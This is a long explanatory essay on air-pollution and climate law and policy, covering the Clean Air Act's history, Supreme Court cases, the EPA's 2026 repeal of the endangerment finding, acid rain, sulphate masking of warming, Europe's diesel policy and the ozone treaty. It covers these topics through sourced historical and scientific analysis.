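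Muskie and other senators had also attended a 1966 conference where speakers discussed carbon dioxide as a pollutant, according to Inside Climate News' *Memo to the Supreme Court*. One speaker, John Middleton, who later ran the EPA's first air programme, included carbon dioxide in a list of pollutants from cars. As Lanier-Christensen says in Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change* (2024), climate science and air pollution were "very much intertwined" in the 1960s.

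In the statute, Congress told the EPA to protect public welfare as well as public health, and it defined effects on welfare to include effects on "weather" and "climate".

This is good evidence that senior people in the White House and Congress knew scientists were worried about carbon dioxide, but weaker evidence that Congress meant to regulate the gas. Muskie did not name carbon dioxide in his warning, and scientists at the time were also debating whether particles might cool the planet. The word "weather" could refer to fog and rain near a factory. An article in one senator's files doesn't show why 73 senators voted for the bill.

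Oreskes herself supplies some evidence on the other side. In the interview *Science historian Naomi Oreskes schools the Supreme Court on climate change* (McKenzie, 2024), she recalls one of Muskie's former aides telling her that "we weren't even thinking about CO2". She found this hard to reconcile with the documents, and a recollection from decades later is not very reliable. But she accepts that Muskie's staff were mainly concerned with smog, and thinks they were right to put it first.

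Oreskes's better argument is that Congress deliberately left room for pollutants that scientists did not yet fully understand. In the 1960s experts disagreed about what kind of pollutant carbon dioxide was. A commission of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) wrote in 1965 that people did not normally consider it one, because it was harmless to breathe at many times its usual concentration, but also warned that it might melt glaciers and raise the seas. Officials often said they would deal with such pollutants "in due course", which Oreskes thinks meant within about ten years. If she is right, Congress could have intended the Act to cover carbon dioxide eventually, even if hardly any senators were thinking of it when they voted.

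Congressional hearings and debates are the best place to test this. Grist reports that Oreskes has found more than 100 hearings held before the 1970 Act that examined carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect. She and her co-authors planned to describe them in a second article, which they called forthcoming in 2023. It does not seem to have appeared by December 2026.

### "In its infancy"

In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 Supreme Court case about carbon dioxide from cars, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that when Congress passed the Clean Air Act, "the study of climate change was in its infancy". Oreskes and colleagues call this misleading. They suggest that Stevens may have taken the phrase from a 1970 report by the Council on Environmental Quality, which described deliberate attempts to change the weather in similar terms.

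Stevens was wrong if he meant that legislators in 1970 could not have known about the danger. Climate science was a much smaller field then, and nobody could say with confidence how fast the planet would warm, but the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide in 1896. The physicist Knut Ångström objected that water vapour already absorbed the same heat, so extra carbon dioxide would make little difference. In the mid-1950s the physicist Gilbert Plass used better measurements to show that the overlap was only partial. He calculated that a doubling would warm the planet by 3.6°C, which is within the range scientists give today.

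His remark did not decide the case, because he thought Congress had written the Act broadly enough to cover problems it did not foresee. The remark mattered more later, when opponents of climate regulation argued that Congress could not have meant to give the EPA authority over such a large problem.

### Why air-quality standards suited soot and sulphur

The most important part of the 1970 Act is a system of national air-quality standards. The EPA lists common pollutants and sets two limits on how much of each the outdoor air may contain. The "primary" limit must protect health with an adequate margin of safety, and the "secondary" limit must protect welfare, which includes crops and buildings. Each state then writes a plan to reduce pollution in any area that exceeds the limits, for instance by making a power plant install scrubbers. If the plan is inadequate, the EPA can impose its own.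 The 1970 Act generally gave states three years from approval of their plans to meet the primary limits.

This works fairly well for soot and sulphur dioxide, because the people breathing the worst air usually live near the sources, and the state can order those sources to clean up. Both pollutants also clear from the air quickly enough to make a three-year deadline realistic. But the system had a serious gap, because a plant could meet the local limit by building a taller chimney, which sent its sulphur dioxide elsewhere to fall as acid rain.

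Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so its concentration is nearly the same in every county. In 2009 two campaign groups asked the EPA to set a limit of 350 parts per million, when the air already contained about 387. Every county would have exceeded that limit. No state could have met it, even by shutting down all its power plants and cars, because most of the excess came from other places and earlier decades. If the EPA had chosen 450 instead, every county would have complied without doing anything. The agency has never set an air-quality standard for carbon dioxide.

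Other parts of the Act limit emissions at the source, regardless of local air quality. Section 202 covers new vehicles and section 111 covers industrial plants. A limit on how much carbon dioxide a new car may emit per mile makes as much sense in Montana as in Los Angeles, so most of the legal fight over climate change has been about these two sections.

### *Massachusetts v. EPA* and the endangerment finding

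In 1999 a group of organisations asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, saying that Congress had not given it authority over climate change and that limits would be unwise even if it had. Massachusetts, which was losing coastline to the rising sea, sued along with other states.

Section 202 requires the EPA to regulate any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgment, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The 1970 version referred to pollution "which endangers" health or welfare, which could suggest that the agency needed proof. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's limits on lead in petrol even though the agency could not prove how much harm the lead was doing, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the clause to endorse that decision. Congress also specified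 that an air pollutant could be any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. The wording that later helped to bring carbon dioxide under the law therefore came partly from the dispute over leaded petrol.

The states won by five votes to four. Stevens wrote that the Court had "little trouble concluding" that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles if it judged that they contributed to climate change. The agency could decline only for reasons connected to that question, not because it generally preferred some other policy. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that such a broad definition would make even a Frisbee an air pollutant. He thought the EPA could reasonably take "air pollution" to mean dirty air near the ground.

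In its endangerment finding of December 2009, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten the health and welfare "of current and future generations", as quoted in the National Law Review, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. A law that Congress had passed because of smog now formally protected people not yet born. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the finding in 2012.

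Other parts of the Act did not always suit greenhouse gases. Under one programme, companies need a permit to build or expand a plant that would emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. A plant that emits 250 tons of sulphur dioxide is a substantial polluter, but a large block of flats can emit that much carbon dioxide just by heating its rooms. The EPA estimated that applying these thresholds to greenhouse gases would increase permit applications from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, so it raised the threshold for those gases. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that an agency could not change numbers that Congress had written into a statute, but it let the EPA limit greenhouse gases from plants that already needed a permit because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from stationary sources.

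### *West Virginia v. EPA*

In 2015 the EPA used section 111 to require states to cut carbon dioxide from existing power plants. That section bases limits on the "best system of emission reduction", which for soot might be a filter on the chimney. Few plants had a comparable device for carbon dioxide, so the EPA based its limits partly on replacing coal with gas, wind and solar power.

The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect, and ruled against it six to three in 2022. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency that claims power over a matter of "vast economic and political significance" must show that Congress clearly gave it that power. Roberts thought the phrase about the best system was too vague to let the EPA reorganise how the country generates electricity.

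McKenzie overstates this decision's effect in writing that it "all but reversed" the 2007 one. The Court did not question that greenhouse gases are air pollutants, and the EPA could still require power plants to operate more cleanly. But anyone who wanted to use the Act against climate change now had to explain why Congress had never plainly said it could be used that way.

The Court also said that judges should look at context and history in such cases, which gave the archives a new legal importance. Oreskes and colleagues found that officials had discussed the economic stakes by 1969. Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, expected limits on carbon dioxide to have huge consequences for the car industry. Oreskes takes this as evidence that Congress understood how large a task it was giving the EPA. A sceptical judge could draw the opposite conclusion, because if members of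 Congress knew how much was at stake, they had good reason to name carbon dioxide in the part of the Act that authorised limits, and they did not. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the Act contains no specific authority for a trading scheme in carbon dioxide.

Michael Burger, a climate law expert at Columbia, praised the research but told Inside Climate News that there was a "big question mark" over how much weight the Court would give history that did not support its preferred result.

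### The 2026 repeal

On 12 February 2026 the EPA announced that it was rescinding the endangerment finding and repealing every federal limit on greenhouse gases from vehicles, going back to the 2012 model year. It did not change its standards for smog-forming pollutants, according to Mondaq's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The agency would therefore keep using the Clean Air Act against smog, the problem that first prompted the law.

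The EPA's main argument is that section 202 covers only pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure", as Mondaq's *EPA's Rescission Of GHG Endangerment Finding Sets Up A High‑Stakes Legal Fight* explains. Scalia took a similar view in 2007. The agency calls its interpretation the "best reading" of the statute, a phrase from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to any reasonable agency reading. The EPA also argues that climate change is a major question that Congress would not have left to it without saying so.

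Supporters of the repeal see this as a matter of democracy. A brief from the Office of Senator Ted Cruz (2026) argues that the major questions doctrine preserves Congress's role as lawmaker. Climate rules can impose very large costs, and voters can remove a senator but not an EPA official. However, Congress has not overturned the Court's 2007 reading of the Act. In 2022 it even added spending programmes to the Act that define greenhouse gases as air pollutants, although these did not order the EPA to limit emissions from cars.

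The most telling criticism comes from someone who agrees with the EPA about what Congress meant and once drafted a brief arguing that section 202 does not authorise rules aimed at climate change. His post for The Volokh Conspiracy, *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), nonetheless calls the agency's arguments "weak and unpersuasive", because the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007 and rarely revisits its own interpretation of a statute. *Loper Bright* doesn't help the EPA either, since Roberts wrote there that earlier decisions about what statutes mean still stand. The post argues that if the Court misread the Act in 2007, correcting the mistake is up to Congress. The Court could still overrule itself, and all five justices in the 2007 majority have since left.

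The EPA also says that its vehicle limits were futile, because even eliminating all greenhouse gases from new American vehicles would have at most a trivial effect on the climate. But this argument applies to almost any source of a gas that mixes worldwide. If 100 sources each produced 1% of the world's emissions, a regulator could excuse every one of them for the same reason, and the planet would warm as if there were no rules. The test in Section 202 is only whether vehicles contribute to the pollution. In 2007 the EPA made a similar point when it argued that Massachusetts had no right to sue, and the majority answered that agencies usually deal with large problems step by step.

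When the EPA proposed the repeal in 2025, it also argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the 2009 finding. It relied heavily on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen. In January 2026 a federal court held that the department had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced, and the EPA dropped the report and the scientific arguments from its final rule. The agency now says it does not need to settle the science because it has no authority to act on it.

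### The case as of December 2026

Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on 18 February, the day the repeal was officially published, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. A coalition of 24 states, along with cities and counties, followed in March. Some of the challengers also asked the EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical analysis done after the public comment period had ended.

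A group of young people asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the repeal while the case continued. The court refused on 5 October, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It also refused to pause the case until the EPA had answered the requests for reconsideration, and gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments. By the start of December the court had not ruled on the repeal itself, so the United States still had no federal greenhouse gas limits for vehicles.

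The argument has spread to power plants. On 1 October, a coalition led by New York challenged the EPA's recent repeal of limits on the plants' greenhouse gas emissions (Setty, 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

If the courts agree that the EPA has no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations could not regulate them under the Act either, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Only Congress could then restore that authority. The ruling might also expose companies to new lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked states from suing power companies over global warming under federal common law, because Congress had already given the EPA the job of regulating greenhouse gases. A ruling that Congress had not done so would make the reason for blocking such suits much weaker.

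### What the broad wording achieved

The open wording gave the EPA a power that Congress probably would not have granted later. In 2009 the House passed a bill to cap greenhouse gases, but the Senate never voted on it. Without the older Act, the United States would probably have had fuel-economy rules in the 2010s but no federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars.

But the power came very late for a pollutant that accumulates in the atmosphere. The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, 326 in 1970 and 384 in 2007. More than half of the increase up to the Court's decision came after Congress passed the Act. American rules could have prevented only part of this later increase, because most of the emissions came from other countries.

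The wording also left the decision to whoever ran the EPA. The agency's top lawyer concluded in 1998, under Bill Clinton, that it could regulate carbon dioxide. The agency took the opposite position under George W. Bush in 2003, used the power under Barack Obama in 2009, and gave it up under Donald Trump in 2026, though the relevant words in section 202 did not change. Carmakers plan new models years ahead, so a limit that may disappear after the next election gives them much less reason to invest in cleaner engines.

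More specific laws are harder to undo. In 2020 Congress ordered an 85% cut over 15 years in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the planet. The EPA cannot cancel that target by reinterpreting a general phrase, though a later Congress could repeal it.

Legislators can also combine broad wording with a definite instruction. If officials in 1970 expected to deal with carbon dioxide within about ten years, Congress could have named the gas and told the EPA to decide by 1980 whether to limit it. A court could have enforced that deadline, and judges would have had much less reason to argue about what Muskie intended. But the instruction might have lost him support. Jennings Randolph, who chaired the committee that handled his bill, was a senator from West Virginia, where many voters mined coal.

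## When a remedy for one harm relieves or worsens another

A single law can cover both smog and carbon dioxide, but a measure that reduces one may do nothing about the other, as with the Keystone plant's scrubbers, or may make it worse. Other measures have had large side effects, some of them beneficial. Officials could have predicted several of these effects from the chemistry, and scientists had warned them of at least one.

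### Taller chimneys

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, officials judged a town's air by instruments near the ground. A power company could lower the readings by emitting less sulphur dioxide, or by releasing the same amount higher up, where the wind is faster and the smoke spreads out before it comes down. In the simplest textbook model of a smoke plume, the highest concentration at ground level is inversely proportional to the square of the height at which the plume levels off, so doubling that height cuts the highest reading by three quarters without reducing the sulphur emitted.

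Companies responded by building taller chimneys. The United States had 2 chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Information on Tall Smokestacks and Their Contribution to Interstate Transport* (2011). The tallest chimney at a coal plant is 1,038 feet high, in Rockport, Indiana. About a third of the tall chimneys operating in 2010 were in five states along the Ohio River Valley, where the wind often carries smoke towards the Northeast.

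Some states encouraged tall chimneys. In 1972 the EPA approved a Georgia plan that let a plant emit more if it had a taller chimney. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and in 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that states could rely on height only where emission controls were infeasible or insufficient. *Good Engineering Practice and the Tall Stack Rules*, a law journal note, quotes the court's remark that scientists increasingly blamed damage to health on acid sulphates more than on sulphur dioxide itself. Sulphates are particles that form from the gas as it travels. A tall chimney therefore lowered sulphur dioxide readings near the plant, while the more harmful pollutant formed farther away.

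Some of the sulphur also becomes sulphuric acid, which falls in rain and snow. Cary Institute's *50 years after its discovery, acid rain has lessons for climate change* reports that Gene Likens and his colleagues found rain with a pH of 4.1 in the White Mountains of New Hampshire in the 1960s. Unpolluted rain has a pH of about 5.6, and each whole step on the pH scale is a tenfold change in acidity, so this rain was roughly 30 times as acidic.

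Sulphur dioxide is a flow pollutant in the air, but the damage it does on the ground can accumulate. The acid it forms washes calcium out of the soil faster than weathering rock replaces it, and releases aluminium that poisons fish. *Air Pollution Control Laws in North America* points out that even low levels can do serious damage if they continue for many years. A law that regulated current concentrations in local air was badly suited to damage that built up over decades in another state's lakes.

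Nobody knows how much of the acid rain resulted from making chimneys taller. The scientists and officials whom GAO consulted agreed that tall chimneys generally spread pollution further, but they could not separate the effect of height from the effects of weather, total emissions and smoke temperature. Temperature matters because hot smoke from a short chimney can rise higher than cool smoke from a tall one.

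Likens and his colleague Herbert Bormann suspected that filtering soot from coal smoke had also made rain more acidic, because the filters removed alkaline ash that had neutralised some of the acid. *Acidity in Rainwater*, a published reply, disputes this, arguing that filters had improved far too little to explain so large a change. It accepts that tall chimneys and filters had reduced soot nearby, but calls their effect on acid across the region an unanswered question.

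### From a limit on height to a limit on sulphur

In 1977 Senator Muskie complained that polluters were "encouraged to substitute unlimited stack height for any further control of emissions". Congress added section 123 to the Act that year. It stopped states from giving a plant credit for any part of a chimney above the height that "good engineering practice" required, meaning roughly the height that keeps nearby buildings from dragging the smoke to the ground. For newer plants, the EPA's usual formula is

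creditable height = H + 1.5L

where H is the height of the nearby building and L is its height or width, whichever is smaller. A boiler house 240 feet tall and at least as wide would justify a 600-foot chimney. If the company built one of 800 feet, the state had to set the plant's emission limit as if the top 200 feet did not exist.

Section 123 removed a reason to build very tall chimneys, but it did not ban them or require plants to shorten existing ones. A 600-foot chimney still sends sulphur a long way. Congress also required plants to control their emissions continuously, according to *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), so they could no longer comply just by cutting production from time to time. But many older plants kept running without scrubbers. As late as 2010, GAO found that 56% of the boilers connected to tall chimneys had no scrubbers.

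The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, and eventually capped the total from power plants at 8.95 million tons. A company needed a permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emitted. It could install scrubbers, burn coal with less sulphur, or buy allowances from a company that had cut its emissions more cheaply. Building a taller chimney no longer helped a company comply, because each ton used up an allowance wherever it landed.

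EPA reported that power plants emitted 7.6 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 2008, two years before the final cap applied. Their emissions are now more than 95% below the levels before the programme, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results*, and the sulphate that falls in rain and snow has dropped by more than 70%. The agency attributes part of these declines to later rules and to changes in the energy industry, which has replaced much of its coal with gas.

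Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than the air. A decade after the law passed, critics could still argue that it had done little or nothing for either, as one would expect if soils take decades to replace lost calcium. The number of monitored lakes and streams receiving more acid than they can tolerate has since fallen by 81%. The Cary Institute reported that red spruce, which acid rain had badly weakened, were growing at twice their average rate for the previous century.

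Congress had acted mainly to save lakes and forests, but the programme also protected people's lungs. An analysis that EPA cited valued its health benefits in 2010 at more than $120 billion, about 40 times its cost. A single limit on sulphur dioxide reduced both the immediate harm to health and the accumulating harm to lakes and forests because the gas caused both.

### Sulphur that hides warming

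The cap also had a drawback that hardly anyone mentioned in 1990. The sulphate particles that damage people's lungs also cool the planet. They reflect sunlight back into space, and they give water vapour something to condense on, so clouds form with more and smaller droplets. Such clouds reflect more light than clouds that hold the same water in fewer, larger droplets.

The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* estimates that by the 2010s greenhouse gases had probably warmed the planet by 1.0 to 2.0°C, while other human influences, mainly small particles, had cooled it by 0 to 0.8°C. Its central estimate for the cooling is 0.4°C. Carbon Brief's *How human-caused aerosols are masking global warming* puts the cooling somewhat higher, saying that without these particles the planet would already be close to 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, instead of about 1.4°C.

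In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, lowered the limit on sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Ships' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 80%, or 9 million tonnes a year. Clouds over the open ocean form in fairly clean air, so ships' exhaust had been brightening them more than it would have brightened clouds over a polluted city.

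Scientists disagree about how much warming the shipping rule caused. They usually measure such an effect in watts per square metre of forcing, the change in how much energy the planet gains. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.9. Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration* that most published estimates for the shipping rule fall between 0.05 and 0.10. Carbon Brief puts the resulting warming at about 0.04°C. A much higher early estimate suggested that the rule could at least double the rate of warming during the 2020s.

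The dispute is hard to settle with measurements because cloud cover and temperature vary widely from year to year. *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (2026), a preprint, argues that most models underestimate the warming because of how they treat the exhaust just after it leaves the ship, on a scale too small for them to represent. A referee called the work very useful but noted that it used only one climate model and had large uncertainties.

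China's clean-up was larger. Since about 2010, East Asia has cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by roughly 20 million tonnes a year, or 75%. Samset and colleagues ran eight climate models ten times each with both weak and strong air-quality rules in East Asia. On average, a cut of this size warmed the planet by 0.07°C. Results ranged from 0.15°C of warming to slight cooling, largely because the models represent clouds over the North Pacific differently.

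The average is equivalent to 0.05°C per decade since 2010. With natural variation removed, the planet has been warming about 0.06°C per decade faster than before, so the clean-up could account for most of the acceleration. Samset and colleagues describe their figure as an upper limit because it assumes that all the warming from the cuts has already happened.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The role of reduced aerosol masking from air pollutant emission reductions*, attribute a smaller share of the acceleration to China. Using two models, they estimated that cuts in air pollution worldwide between 2013 and 2023 explained 52% of the acceleration (range 14% to 90%). China contributed less than half of the forcing (0.07 out of 0.16), so if warming is proportional to forcing, its clean-up explains a little under a quarter of the acceleration. The two papers cover different years and define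 the earlier trend differently, which may explain part of the gap between their estimates. Cleaner air has probably sped up warming, but estimates of China's contribution still differ widely.

The effect should fade in any case. East Asia has less than 10 million tonnes of annual sulphur dioxide emissions left to cut, so it can't repeat the reduction of the last 15 years.

### Why governments should still clean the air

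Greenhouse gases caused the extra warming that appeared after China cut its sulphur pollution. The sulphate had been offsetting part of their effect, but it was also contributing to a very large number of deaths, so the warming does not mean that China should have kept polluting. Skeptical Science points out in its discussion of the clean-up that fine particles contribute to millions of deaths a year worldwide.

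The offset also gets harder to maintain. If sulphate offsets 0.4°C of warming and greenhouse gases add another 0.2°C every decade, keeping the temperature steady with sulphate alone would mean doubling the amount in the air within 20 years and tripling it within 40, and deaths would rise too. This assumes each extra tonne cools as much as the last. It probably cools less, because clouds already full of particles brighten less when more are added.

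If people then stopped emitting sulphur for any reason, the sulphate would be gone within weeks. The carbon dioxide would remain, so decades of warming that the sulphate had masked would arrive almost at once. Samset and colleagues cite simulations in which most of the resulting temperature change happened within two years.

Some scientists have proposed spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, well above the air people breathe, to keep the cooling without most of the lung damage. Robert Allen, one of Samset's co-authors, thinks the world might have to do this if it were desperate, but he warns of disrupted rainfall, food shortages and political conflict. In *Cleaner East Asian air unmasks a much hotter planet* (2025), he calls cleaner air "a no-brainer for public health" and says that governments must cut carbon dioxide and methane as well. Cutting methane is especially useful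 because it can fairly soon offset some of the warming that cleaner air exposes.

### Europe's diesel cars

European governments made the opposite mistake with diesel, worsening a present harm to reduce a future one. In 1998 European carmakers promised the European Commission that they would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. Diesel engines were the easiest way to move towards that target. Most European countries also taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, and from 2001 Britain based its annual tax on new cars mainly on their carbon dioxide emissions.

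A diesel engine burns fuel more efficiently than a petrol engine, but it cuts carbon dioxide by less than it cuts fuel use, because a litre of diesel gives off about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide and a litre of petrol about 2.3. A diesel car that uses 25% fewer litres than a similar petrol car emits about 12% less carbon dioxide.

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, and at such temperatures nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles. A petrol car's catalytic converter removes most of the nitrogen oxides from its exhaust, but it doesn't work properly when the exhaust contains spare oxygen, as diesel exhaust does, so diesel cars need separate and more expensive equipment.

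European law allowed for this difference by setting a weaker limit for diesel cars. From 2000, a new diesel car could emit 0.50 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, more than three times the 0.15 grams allowed for a petrol car. Diesel cars exceeded even this limit on the road, because officials tested them only in laboratories. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected when a car was being tested and turned up the pollution controls during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

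Cheating by carmakers accounted for only part of the harm from diesel exhaust. Jonson, Borken-Kleefeld and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of excess NOx emissions from diesel cars*, estimated that nitrogen oxides from diesel cars and vans caused almost 10,000 early deaths in Europe in 2013. About half of these would have been avoided if the vehicles had met their legal limits on the road, and about 80% if they had emitted as little as petrol cars. The difference, roughly 3,000 deaths, resulted from emissions that the law permitted from diesel cars but that petrol cars did not produce.

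Europe's shift to diesel cars brought little climate benefit. By 2017 the average new diesel car in the European Union emitted only about 3% less carbon dioxide in official tests than the average new petrol car, partly because buyers chose diesel engines for larger cars. Diesel's share of new car sales in western Europe rose from about one in seven in 1990 to more than half by 2011. Part of that rise would have happened without climate policy, because many governments had taxed diesel lightly for decades to help hauliers and farmers, and the engines had become quieter and more powerful.

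Europe could have favoured low carbon dioxide emissions and still held diesel cars to the same nitrogen oxide limit as petrol cars. Diesel cars would have cost more, and carmakers would have had a stronger reason to develop hybrids. The European Union eventually brought the diesel and petrol limits close together, and in 2017 it began to require emissions tests on the road.

### Coal and methane

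Replacing coal with wind or solar power reduces both carbon dioxide and fine particles, because burning coal produces both. The health gain is a co-benefit, a reduction in one harm that comes from a measure aimed at another. West, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Co-benefits of mitigating global greenhouse gas emissions*, compared a future with global limits on greenhouse gases to one without them. They estimated that the limits would prevent about 500,000 early deaths from air pollution in 2030, 1.3 million in 2050 and 2.2 million in 2100. They valued the prevented deaths at $50 to $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, more than they expected the cuts to cost in 2030 and 2050.

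Most of these benefits go to people near the sources or downwind, and they begin soon after the pollution falls. The climate benefit of the same measure is spread over the whole world and arrives over centuries. A country therefore has a selfish reason to act, since people near its coal plants benefit whatever other countries do.

The health co-benefit of closing a coal plant depends on how much the plant would otherwise have polluted. By Henneman and colleagues' estimates, closing Keystone before it had scrubbers would have prevented about eight times as many deaths a year as closing it afterwards. A government that cares only about health can therefore keep burning coal and get most of the benefit from scrubbers, often for less money. China's clean-up partly followed this course. The health case for closing coal plants weakens as countries clean them up.

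Closing a plant that has no scrubbers also removes the sulphate that was offsetting some of its warming. The planet may warm slightly faster for some years, until the avoided carbon dioxide has a larger effect than the lost sulphate.

Cutting methane leaks from gas wells avoids this trade-off, because the leaks emit little or no sulphate, which cools the planet. It also improves health as well as slowing warming, because methane helps to form ozone near the ground, which damages lungs and crops. But methane spreads around the world before most of it reacts, so the people who breathe cleaner air may live on another continent from the well, and they benefit over a decade or so. UNEP's 2021 methane assessment estimated that cutting human-caused emissions by 45% by 2030 would prevent about 255,000 early deaths a year and avoid nearly 0.3°C of warming by the 2040s. By comparison, Carbon Brief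 attributes about 0.14°C of the last two decades' warming to cuts in sulphur and other particles.

### A test for new measures

Before adopting a remedy, a government can ask whether the remedy would remove a shared cause, move the harm elsewhere, or remove something that was masking another harm. When two harms share a cause, officials should add up the benefits of reducing both, because one benefit alone may not justify the expense. When a remedy moves the harm, they need a limit on the total, like the 1990 cap, or on whatever is likely to increase. When it exposes a hidden harm, they should usually still adopt it and start dealing with the hidden harm sooner.

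An assessment of whether a remedy moves harm elsewhere has to include other pollutants and other people. Tall chimneys moved sulphur from the surrounding county to another state. Switching to diesel cars slightly reduced emissions of carbon dioxide, which harms people around the world for centuries, but increased emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harmed people living beside busy roads at the time.

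A single measure can relieve some harms and worsen others. Scrubbers at coal plants remove sulphur dioxide, which contributes to both lung disease and acid rain. But they turn the sulphur into a solid that the company has to sell or bury, and they use some of the plant's energy, so the company must burn slightly more coal to supply the same electricity. They also reduce the amount of sulphate in the air, which adds to warming because sulphate cools the planet. People living near the Keystone coal plant were still far better off with the scrubbers. Identifying the side effects of a measure is therefore not enough to judge it, and someone also has to estimate how large they are.

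Anticipating a remedy's other harms also depends on the science available at the time. A National Academies report from the 1970s noted that the effects of acid rain had received attention only very recently. A legislator in 1970 could have worked out that sulphur from a tall chimney must come down somewhere, but few people knew what it would do there. Europe's governments had less excuse over diesel, because scientists advising the British government warned in 1993 that more diesel cars would worsen city air unless manufacturers dealt with soot and nitrogen oxides. Britain linked its car tax to carbon dioxide eight years later.

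## Ozone, nuclear tests and antibiotics

Governments have responded very differently to clear early warnings. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and governments have since ended almost all use of these chemicals. In 1945 physicists in Chicago warned American officials that the atomic bomb would lead to an arms race. Governments later stopped most nuclear fallout but not the arms race. Also in 1945, Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that careless use of the drug would produce bacteria it could not kill. Drug-resistant infections now contribute to more than four million deaths a year.

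### A prediction about spray cans

The ozone layer, 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they do not burn, poison people or react with much. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gases went after people released them. They found nothing in the lower air that would destroy CFCs, so the gases would drift up until ultraviolet light broke them apart and freed their chlorine. Each chlorine atom (Cl) would then attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

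Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 molecules of ozone. The most common CFCs last 50 to 100 years, which makes them stock pollutants.

When Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, nobody had measured any loss of ozone. But Americans began to buy fewer aerosol cans, and some manufacturers switched to other propellants, which were often cheaper. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but most of Europe made only modest cuts.

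The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, because CFCs were harder to replace in these uses. World production of CFCs dipped and then grew again in the 1980s as these uses expanded. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer continued emissions would eventually destroy, from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% by 1984. At that point, waiting for better science would have seemed the right decision.

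### What the negotiators knew in 1987

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions that make chlorine far more destructive. These reactions occur on the surfaces of icy cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold over Antarctica.

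Two months earlier, countries had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs. They began negotiating limits in December 1986. The United States wanted an eventual cut of 95%, while the European Community, which exported a lot of CFCs, at first wanted little more than a freeze. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, countries agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

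Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the ozone hole did not cause this agreement. Scientists still had three competing explanations for the hole (chlorine, winds and the solar cycle), so the delegates set it aside and relied on forecasts of gradual global ozone loss. By his account, they imposed costs on industry because of a danger that nobody had yet observed.

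The political scientist Karen Litfin doubts that the delegates could set the hole aside so completely. In *Ozone Discourses* she argues that the hole made precaution much easier to defend, whatever the official basis for the talks. The size of the cut supports Benedick. Models of the time suggested that halving CFCs would keep the global ozone loss small, and a delegate who blamed CFCs for the hole would have had reason to demand a ban. But Litfin's account helps to explain why governments that had agreed only on research in early 1985 accepted a 50% cut two and a half years later.

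American officials also had a deadline. In 1977 Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to act against substances that could reasonably be expected to endanger the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the agency in 1984 for failing to do so, and under the settlement the EPA had to decide by late 1987 whether to regulate. American companies that expected new rules at home wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones.

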